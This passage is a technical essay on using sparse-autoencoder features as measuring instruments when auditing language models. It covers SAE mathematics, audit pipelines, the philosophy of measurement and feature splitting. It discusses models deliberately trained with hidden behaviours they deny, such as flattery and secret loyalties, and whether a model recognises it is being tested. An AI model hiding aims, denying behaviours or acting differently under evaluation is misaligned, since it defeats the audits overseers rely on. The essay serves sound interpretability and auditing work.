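# Sparse-autoencoder features as measuring instruments in model audits

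## What a sparse autoencoder is and how auditors read it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state as a short list of active units. People or other language models then give each unit a plain-language label, such as "contract language" or "security bypass". Auditors use these labelled units to investigate a language model for hidden or unintended behaviour, which its answers alone may not reveal. Each unit yields a number for each piece of text. That number, and any audit finding based on it, depends on both what the model computed and how the SAE was built.

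Several groups brought the method to language models in 2023 by training SAEs on small networks, including a group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported features for famous people, cities, flaws in computer code and deception. They warned against reading much into the deception features, since a model can represent lying without ever doing so.

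### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, a vector of numbers called the activation represents that token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation. Later layers work from these activations, so any information the model has extracted from a text, such as its language, its topic, or perhaps signs that it is a test, must be somewhere in them.

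The obvious way to look for it is to examine one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number in one of these vectors. This sometimes works. A 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), found single neurons that respond to French text or to program code. But switching off one French neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model did not depend much on that one neuron. The study also found neurons in early layers that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated strings of text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, are hard to label because no single description fits them.

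Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. In the first, the concepts' directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons' axes. If a layer with two neurons stores two concepts in directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes, each neuron responds to both concepts, but no information is lost. The second is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, so any further concept needs a direction that overlaps with some of the others. Measuring the strength of one concept then also picks up a little of the overlapping concepts, which is called interference.

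Superposition works well if each concept is rare. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible case, which stores two concepts in a single number *h*. Concept A adds 1 to *h* when present, and concept B subtracts 1. A reader who takes a positive value to mean A and a negative value to mean B is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept is present independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*², and the reader recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each concept's variance. At *p* = 1% that is about 99%. A purely linear reader, who may only multiply *h* by a constant and add another, recovers only half, however rare the concepts are. The first reader does better because it ignores anything below zero when reading a concept, and SAEs use the same rule.

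Templeton and colleagues base their work on the superposition hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, with most strengths at zero. Neither hypothesis is settled. For instance, models appear to represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in a plane, which does not fit the idea that each concept has one direction and one strength. However, correlated one-dimensional concepts squeezed into a layer could also trace a circle. This matters for auditors because an SAE still returns a decomposition when the assumptions behind it fail, as Shi and colleagues point out.

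### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Let **x** be an activation with *m* numbers, and let *n* be the number of units in the SAE, usually many times larger than *m*. These units are the latents. The encoder computes a value for each of them:

**z** = ReLU(*E***x** + **b**)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, **b** holds one learned constant (a bias) per latent, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latent values:

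**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**

Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space that belongs to one latent, and **c** is a constant offset. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and *n* is the dictionary size. Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise, on average over a large number of activations,

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, here in its L1 form, and λ sets its weight. Because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, there are generally many ways to rebuild an activation exactly, and the squared error is the same for all of them. The penalty favors those that use few latents. However, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction. Templeton and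 colleagues prevent this by multiplying each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction, and other designs fix the lengths at one.

The autoencoder is trained only on unlabeled activations, so someone must examine each latent afterwards to work out what, if anything, it means.

Two figures summarise how a finished SAE behaves. L0 is the average number of latents with a value above zero on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces:

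explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) / (mean of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²)

where **x̄** is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each of them L0 was below 300 and explained variance was at least 0.65, so as much as a third of the variation may have lain outside anything the latents could report.

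### A worked example

In this example, the model's activations each consist of three numbers, and the SAE has four latents and an offset **c** of zero. The activation to decompose is **x** = (1.2, 1.6, 0.3). The labels and weights below are invented.

| Latent | Label | Encoder row | Bias | Sum | Value after ReLU | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
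| 2 | contracts | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | questions | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | French contracts | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The code is (0, 0, 0, 2), with one active latent. Its reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.3). The squared error is 0.09, about 2% of the activation's squared length.

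The code (0, 0, 0.3, 2) would have rebuilt the activation perfectly. But with λ at 0.5, keeping latent 3 at 0.3 adds 0.15 to the penalty and reduces squared error by only 0.09, so dropping it lowers the training loss. With λ at 0.2, it would add only 0.06 and be worth keeping. The value of λ, which someone chose before training, therefore determines whether an auditor sees any sign of a question in this text. The table could also mislead an auditor about the language, because latent 1 is labelled "French text" but reads zero on this French text, since latent 4 already covers the case.

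### Types of SAE

The L1 penalty grows with the size of latent values as well as with the number of active latents, so it pulls down the readings of latents that ought to be active. Later designs keep the encoder and decoder and change how most latents end up at zero. Shi and colleagues set out the main ones:

- ReLU with L1, the original design, sets negative sums to zero and relies on λ to push the remaining values down.
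- TopK keeps the *k* largest sums on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses L0 directly and needs no λ.
- BatchTopK makes its selection over a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average number of active latents but allows one token more than another.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets everything below that threshold to zero, and penalises the count of active latents instead of their values.
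- Matryoshka selects latents as BatchTopK does, but also requires nested portions of the dictionary, starting with a small one, to rebuild the activation on their own.

Training can also leave much of a dictionary unused. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. In a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4, an extra training term that makes dead latents fit the leftover error kept the dead share to 7%. Large dictionaries trained without such measures had lost up to 90% of their latents. Even the number of live latents doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. When Google's researchers released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, they said that 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million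 features.

### Linear probes

The main alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, an older and simpler tool that classifies activations by whether one concept is present. To build one, an auditor collects texts with and without the concept, labels them, runs them through the model, and fits a weight vector **w** and a constant *a* so that **w** · **x** + *a* is high when the activation vector **x** comes from the first group and low when it comes from the second. To find out whether a model represents a prompt as a test, the auditor would need a few hundred prompts that are tests, a few hundred that are not, and some confidence that the two sets don't differ systematically in any other way.

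A probe needs labels in advance and detects one concept. An SAE trains without labels and produces thousands or millions of latents, which may represent concepts that nobody thought to look for. This makes SAEs attractive to an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model, but someone must work out afterwards what each latent means. A probe requires one supervised fit per concept, while training the Gemma Scope suite of SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

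Both tools show at most that information is present in a form they can read. A linear probe can recover many properties of the input even from a network with random weights, so a successful probe does not prove that the trained model uses the property. A failed readout does not prove that the information is absent either. In the case of two concepts in one number, a linear readout does poorly, although a slightly different readout recovers both almost perfectly. To learn whether a model uses a direction, auditors have to change the activation along it and see what happens to the output.

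### The steps of an audit

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a complete procedure in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and gave an auditor various tools for finding these behaviours. The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but a human could follow the same steps.

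The first step is to choose a layer. Sheshadri and colleagues took activations from layer 50. Templeton and colleagues had earlier picked the middle of their model because they expected abstract concepts to appear there, and Anthropic later chose a layer about two thirds of the way up. The prompts are 50 fixed questions suited to a general investigation. At every token position, the tool ranks the latents by value and keeps the top 50. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, that would make 100,000 readings, far more than anyone can use, so the tool filters them in two stages. First, a language model removes latents whose labels concern grammar and other low-level matters. It then scores whether the remaining latents at each position share a theme, and the tool drops positions that score below 0.4.

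The researchers chose that threshold through trial runs on 12 models whose hidden behaviour they knew. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. This is a sensible way to tune a tool, but an auditor can't do the same on an unfamiliar model whose hidden behaviour is unknown. The threshold could also filter out a faint trace of a hidden aim among unrelated latents.

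The auditor reads the remaining labels and forms a hypothesis. For example, if labels about praise keep appearing on neutral questions, the model may have learned to flatter. The auditor then chooses system prompts and tests the hypothesis by talking with the model over several turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor must commit to ten predictions, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour.

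Auditors can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and finding latents that match it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public document on the model's testing, Anthropic started with a list of concerns that included deception, distress and awareness of being under evaluation. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and used them to find the matching latents. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the model's training, recorded each latent's highest value in each transcript, and flagged transcripts whose values were in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. By design, this threshold flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts for each latent, so the later filtering matters a great deal. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed clusters in which, for example, the model was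 only reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

For some findings, Anthropic also ran a causal test called steering. The researchers cut transcripts off just before a harmful action, added a latent's direction to the activations at every token, and had the model continue many times. If the rate of the harmful action shifts, the direction has some influence on it, regardless of how the latent is labeled. Anthropic, at least, is already moving to other methods. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a passage of free text.

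### Choices made before the first reading

Every step above takes the labels as given. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical method for writing them. A language model receives ten documents in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it is not, then describes when the latent is active. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) outlines the usual check, which tests whether the description predicts the latent's values on text that wasn't used to write it. Templeton and colleagues relied heavily on the 20 texts with the highest values. Nearly all the strongest examples for their best-known latent mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker values also occur on other bridges and monuments. A label based on the highest values may therefore fit middling values poorly, and an audit will contain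 many middling values.

The other choices are made even earlier, before the audit begins: the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty or the number of active latents, the training text, the layer, and the random seed that sets the starting weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used fairly standard research settings. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B read layer 12 and have 73,728 latents, or 32 for each dimension of the activation. They trained them at five levels of L0 between 80 and 320, on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Most of their comparisons use a single seed, but they used three seeds at one level of L0 to check the spread. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training a second dictionary with a different seed is practical for a model of this size but a much larger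 undertaking for a model the size of Claude.

Auditors often make none of these choices themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues used a dictionary and labels made by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had built them for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the researchers applied them to copies of that model that had been further trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it.

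## From a feature reading to an audit conclusion

An auditor who works with someone else's dictionary is much like a nurse with a mercury thermometer. The nurse infers the patient's temperature from the height of the mercury, relying on facts about the mercury, the glass and the scale that she has probably never checked. The auditor likewise infers something about the model from the value of a latent. Treating a feature as a measuring instrument means asking what must be true for that value to support the auditor's conclusion.

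### Readings and results

Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's indication from the outcome of the measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes an indication, or reading, as the instrument's state after the measurement, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as "the patient's temperature is 38.5 °C, give or take 0.2." Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings. For example, if the patient has just drunk hot tea, the same digits support a different outcome.

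A feature reading is an indication. In the earlier worked example, the latent labelled "French contracts" had a value of 2.0, which is a fact about the SAE. An auditor who sees that number beside the label can easily conclude that the model has recognised a French contract, without noticing that this is a claim about the model.

An instrument is valid, in the ordinary sense, if it measures what people use it to measure. Denny Borsboom, who works on psychological testing, requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the results. Repeatability is a weaker property, meaning that an instrument gives nearly the same reading each time it measures the same thing under the same conditions. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is repeatable but inaccurate.

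An SAE is perfectly repeatable, because its encoder is a fixed formula that returns the same value for the same activation. But a second SAE, trained in the same way, might return a different value. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) describes two hypothetical thermometers that use trained models to turn sensor data into a temperature. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but the gap between their readings changes with the temperature. Žliobaitė counts such a gap as a failure of measurement, not as noise, and proposes a stricter standard called measurement stability, which requires that instruments produced by the same training procedure agree on the same observations, apart from harmless changes of scale. The obvious way to test this for SAEs is to vary the random seed.

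An instrument's resolution is the smallest difference it can show. A thermometer marked in whole degrees can't distinguish 38.2 from 38.4. Similarly, a dictionary with a single latent for all kinds of tests can't distinguish a school exam from a safety evaluation. The detection limit is the smallest amount the instrument can distinguish from zero. In the worked example, latent 3 has a bias of −0.5, so it reads zero until the third number in the activation exceeds 0.5. In a TopK SAE, the limit varies from token to token with the strength of the competing latents.

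According to the vocabulary on the website of NPL India, the country's national measurement institute, calibration first compares an instrument's indications with the values of a measurement standard, then uses that comparison to turn later indications into results. The vocabulary also defines a blank indication as the reading from a sample like the one under study but presumed to lack the quantity of interest. Anthropic's 99th-percentile rule for Claude Mythos Preview does part of this by identifying unusual readings, but it doesn't tie any reading to a known amount of deception or distress.

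An auditor can check a latent by running it on blanks, texts that lack the concept it is meant to detect, and such a test can be decisive. Ernest Rutherford's and Hans Pettersson's physics laboratories once disagreed about whether silicon and certain other elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers looked for faint flashes on a screen, and only Pettersson's assistants saw them. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts.

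Latent values also lack a unit. There is no reason to assume that a latent at 4 indicates twice as much of a concept as the same latent at 2. Similarly, sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Comparisons between different latents, which the *AuditBench* tool relies on for its ranking, are even less reliable. If every direction has length one, the values do share a scale, which is how much each latent adds to the reconstruction, but that may not match how strongly the model represents each concept.

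### Theory in the reading

Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people already know about a thing shapes their observation of it. Thomas Kuhn later argued that what people see depends partly on what experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) fairly criticizes both for leaving the idea vague. The idea is easier to state precisely for instruments. A doctor can learn about a patient from a thermometer reading only if certain theoretical claims are true, such as that a thermometer of this kind, used this way, tracks body temperature closely enough. If those claims are false, they undermine her use of the reading, even if she has never thought about them.

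A feature reading rests on theoretical assumptions, including the sparse, linear picture of concepts set out earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that anyone who chooses a TopK or JumpReLU design also assumes that a concept's activation is rarely both small and important. That assumption may be reasonable for most research, but it is less so for an audit, where a weak activation of a concept such as suspicion or hostility could matter a great deal.

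Most philosophers no longer regard theory-ladenness as a defect in itself. Correct assumptions do no harm, and without any assumptions a recorded number is not evidence of anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about unsupervised methods, which cannot in general separate a dataset into its underlying concepts without assuming something about the data's structure. So a critic of SAEs has to show that a particular assumption is false or that nobody has checked it, not just that SAEs rest on a theory.

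### Checking an instrument without a better one

An instrument is hard to check when there is no other way to measure the quantity. Thermometry faced this problem for well over a century, a history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain the problem. Scientists want to measure a quantity X that they can't observe, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y. To do this, they need a law that expresses X as a function of Y. But they can't test the law without knowing the values of both X and Y, and they have no way to get X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and Bas van Fraassen calls it the problem of coordination.

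Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can agree at 0 and 100 °C but differ in between. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what temperature each mixture should have. When the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which was itself a claim about temperature that John Dalton rejected.

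In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers that he filled at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340. The test is attractive because it needs hardly any theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time. But instruments that agree may share a bias, and the test could not have decided between two types of thermometer that each passed but disagreed with each other.

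Philosophers have also tried to avoid the problem through definition. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes two versions. Percy Bridgman defined each quantity by the procedure that measures it, so rulers and light pulses strictly measure different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Ernst Mach held that the choice of thermometer fluid is a convention, with no fact about which fluid expands most evenly. An auditor could follow either approach and define "suspecting a test" as a high value on a certain latent. The instrument could then never be wrong, but the auditor could no longer use its readings to answer the question about the model that they were hired to answer.

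Chang answers that concepts and instruments improve together. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold, built devices that mostly agreed with it, used the devices to correct the sense, and then built better devices. Auditors can begin in the same way, with cases that everyone accepts, such as prompts that announce a test or models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. It is unclear whether this will work as well as it did for temperature. Tal doubts that the process works for questionnaires about well-being, where ethical judgements affect what counts as a good measure and may differ from case to case. Concepts such as deception seem closer to well-being than to temperature in this respect.

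### What is valid or invalid

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, moved the question away from the instrument. On his argument-based account, validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, and a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this account to benchmarks for machine learning and write the basic form as

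*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the additional assumptions and *I* the inference that someone wants to draw. They don't regard this as a rival to accounts like Borsboom's: his explains what validity consists in, while Kane's is about how to establish it.

The procedure has four steps. The researcher states exactly what she wants to infer, lists the conditions that would make the inference valid, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. She then repeats the steps. Doubt about any condition carries over to the conclusion.

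In an audit, a feature reading can support some conclusions and not others. If a latent labelled "flattery" has a high value in a transcript, that may be reason enough for a person to review the transcript, since little is lost if the reading is wrong. A public statement that the model aims to flatter its users would need much more evidence.

### Four premises

Suppose that a latent fires, meaning that its value rises above zero or above a threshold that the auditor has set. The auditor concludes that the model represents the concept in the label and acts on it. The conclusion needs four premises:

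1. Coverage: the dictionary contains the concept.
2. Response: the latent fires when the concept is present and otherwise not.
3. Label: the label names what the latent responds to.
4. Use: the model uses what the latent tracks.

Coverage depends mainly on the dictionary size and the training text, and to some extent on the random seed. A concept that seldom occurs in the training text contributes little to the average squared error, so the SAE may never learn a latent for it, and some or all of the concept then ends up in the reconstruction error. A firing latent does not guarantee coverage, because an SAE that lacks a latent for a concept still decomposes every activation with the directions it has, and latents for neighbouring concepts may fire instead.

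The response premise covers both recall, which is the share of cases with the concept in which the latent fires, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without the concept in which it fires. The sparsity penalty affects both, since a higher λ sets weak values to zero, as it did with the "questions" latent in the worked example. Dictionary size also matters, because a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can take over cases from a general one. This effect, called absorption, is why the "French text" latent read zero on a French contract.

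The label depends on which texts the labeller saw. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine article. If every doctor in the available texts is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Under the first label, the model infers gender from a profession, while under the second it may only be marking a gender that the text supplied. To tell which label is right, the researcher needs texts where only one of them applies, such as one about a female doctor. Similarly, if most of the tests in the sample used to label a latent are also numbered lists of instructions, "tests" and "numbered instructions" will fit the latent equally well.

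The use premise is about what the model does after the layer that the SAE reads, so no feature reading can establish it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. And the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that copying it into the model's processing of an unrelated input makes the model more likely to treat that input as having the property. A firing latent is evidence only for the first criterion, and testing the other two requires experiments on the model. The choice of layer and reconstruction error both affect these experiments. If part of a concept lies in the error, the model can still use that part after an auditor removes the latent's contribution, and the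 auditor could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

### From silence to absence

Auditors also want to draw conclusions when a latent does not fire. This is harder because there are several possible explanations. The model may not represent the concept, which would be reassuring. But the dictionary may lack the concept, the latent may have missed this case, or the auditor may have watched the wrong latent because its label was wrong.

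Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar inference in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, many teams built models to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did badly. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too small a sample or unrecorded features.

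An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Before looking at a prompt, an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the model represents a concept while processing it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the dictionary contains the concept. If it does, the latent she is watching fires 80% of the time when the model represents the concept. If the model does not represent the concept, or the dictionary lacks it, the latent fires 2% of the time.

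If the model represents the concept, the chance of a reading is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41. If it does not, the chance is 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a reading is

0.3 × 0.41 / (0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.90

and the probability after silence is

0.3 × 0.59 / (0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.21

A reading raises the auditor's confidence from 30% to about 90%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 21%. The table shows what happens if she improves or worsens one number at a time.

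| Change to the example | After a reading | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 21% |
| The dictionary certainly contains the concept | 94% | 8% |
| Recall is 100% | 92% | 18% |
| False alarms are 10% | 66% | 21% |

The false-alarm rate largely determines how strong the evidence is when a latent fires, but it makes almost no difference when the latent stays silent. The evidence from silence depends mostly on coverage, the chance that the dictionary has a latent for the concept. Even with perfect recall, silence lowers the auditor's probability that the concept is present only to about 18%, because there is still an even chance that the dictionary has no latent for it. More prompts of the same kind cannot lower the probability below that, however many leave the latent silent.

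Extra prompts can also weaken a positive finding. Suppose the auditor runs 50 prompts and counts a reading on any of them as positive. With an independent 2% false-alarm rate on each prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A positive result would then raise her probability that the concept is present from 30% to only about 36%, even if a latent for the concept were certain to fire at least once when the concept is present.

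The 90% is only the probability that the model represents the concept. If the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model that represents the concept also acts on it, the probability that the model does both is about 45%.

An easy way to learn more from a latent's failure to fire is to try the latent on a prompt where the concept is known to be present. If it fires there, the probability of coverage rises from 50% to about 98%. If it then does not fire on the original prompt, the probability that the concept is present in that prompt falls to about 9%. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of check in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Because absorption may stop a latent from firing on some cases of its concept, they advise auditors to measure recall and to use causal interventions to test whether absorption explains the failures. The difficulty is knowing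 that the concept is present, which is the coordination problem again. How serious it is depends on the concept.

### "The model does not suspect it is being tested"

An audit might well include the claim that the model did not recognise it was being tested, since good behaviour in a test means less if the model recognised the test. The evidence would be that a set of latents associated with recognising tests did not activate.

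An auditor who wants to deny that a model suspected a test must first decide what she is denying. The prompt may mention tests, the model may have extracted enough information to tell that the prompt is a test, or the model may treat the situation as a test when it chooses its answer. These don't always occur together, and "suspicion" could mean either of the last two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt hold that no single scale can measure concepts of this sort, such as poverty, without loss of meaning. They call for several measures, chosen according to the purpose. For an audit, the third sense is probably the important one, because it affects whether the test results can be trusted.

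Coverage is doubtful for a dictionary trained on ordinary web pages, which contain many school exams but probably few conversations in which someone evaluates an AI system. The even odds in the example may therefore be too optimistic. The label is doubtful for the same reason, since a latent labelled "tests" could respond to exams, blood tests or software checks and have nothing to do with the model's own situation.

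To measure recall, the auditor needs prompts that make the model suspicious. Prompts that announce a test are easy to write, but a latent that fires on them may be responding to the word "test". Prompts that look contrived without saying so would work better, but then she needs another sign that the model has noticed. A similar problem arises with thermometers. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer itself relies on expansion. Allan Franklin and colleagues answered that scientists can calibrate it against a gas thermometer that works on a different principle. For the latent, a linear probe would be only a partly independent check, because it reads the same activations and also looks for a direction. The model's written reasoning, or a change in its behaviour when a prompt looks more realistic, depends on different assumptions.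 Both signs are imperfect, because a model could suspect a test without writing so or acting differently.

An intervention would help test the use premise. The auditor could copy the latent's contribution from a prompt that announces a test into an ordinary prompt and see whether the model starts to behave as it does in tests. If it does, the direction affects the behaviour she cares about, and an inactive reading on that latent is stronger evidence than one on a latent she chose by its label alone.

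If all of this goes fairly well, the auditor can report that the latent did not fire on the prompts in her audit, although it fired on 80% of prompts known to arouse suspicion and changes the model's behaviour when she adds it. This finding is useful but narrower than the claim she started with. To lower the chance of suspicion on a given prompt from 30% to 1% because the latent did not fire once, she would have to be certain that the dictionary contains the concept, and the latent would need a recall of about 98%.

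## Dictionary size and feature splitting

An auditor who worries that a dictionary lacks a concept can try a larger one, which has room for rarer concepts and usually reconstructs activations more accurately. But a larger dictionary also represents the concepts that the smaller one covered with a different set of features, and this can change an audit's findings even when the model and the texts stay the same.

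### How one latent becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on a very small, one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a format for writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This effect is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's "true features".

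Splitting can leave an auditor without a latent for the broad concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, no single latent matches what the model uses after the split.

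Such a split has two possible explanations. The model may have three neighbouring directions for base64, which the small dictionary merged because it had too few latents. In that case, the larger dictionary describes the model better. Or the split may come from the SAE, if the model has one direction for base64 and others for letters and digits, and the large dictionary combined them into "letters in base64" and "digits in base64". The base64 observation doesn't show which explanation is correct, because SAE training tends to produce splits in both cases.

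### Why training rewards splitting

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the sparsity incentive with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. With nine latents, the dictionary can have one for each combination, and a blue square needs only one.

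Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have length one. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs a blue square with two latents, each with value 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary has a "blue square" direction, also of length one, halfway between the blue and square directions, so a single latent with value √2 reconstructs the same activation. The penalty drops to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the model in this example represents colour and shape separately.

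Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general condition that every latent must meet in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty. For a given latent, the condition depends only on the other latents' values at tokens where that latent is silent. The condition rescales each of the other latents so that its average over all tokens is 0 and silence becomes −1. For example, a latent that equals 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 elsewhere averages 0.1, so its active value becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9.

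With two latents, the condition is that the negative of the cosine between their directions lies between the lowest and highest rescaled values that the second latent takes while the first is inactive. The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. With more latents, the list of negated cosines must be a weighted average of the points observed while the first latent is inactive, which means it must lie in the convex hull of those points.

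When one latent is silent, the others must still vary widely. Independent concepts easily meet this condition because the presence of one does not affect the range of the others. Mutually exclusive categories also meet it if each is silent at least half the time.

Latents for a general concept and a special case of it fail this condition. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "dog" and "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the only rescaled value "labrador" takes in those cases is −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. If they don't, some rearrangement will lower the training loss. The dictionary can replace "dog" with a set of breeds, which is splitting, or keep "dog" only for the dogs that no other latent covers, which is absorption. An auditor who finds only breeds should therefore not conclude that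 the model has no general concept of a dog.

Dorrell shows that splitting need not stop at a natural level of detail. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give every activation in the training data its own latent. It can use fewer only where several activations lie on the same ray from the SAE's offset, or where activations are so close to the offset that encoding them would increase the sparsity penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error. This is strong evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries converge on the model's true features.

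The theory describes an ideal dictionary, while real SAEs have simpler encoders and often use TopK or JumpReLU instead of L1. But it fits at least one real SAE. Dorrell checked 3,700 frequently active latents in an L1 dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no pair that violated the condition on the training text. Violations did appear when the same SAE was applied to activations from other layers, so the condition does not hold automatically.

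### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

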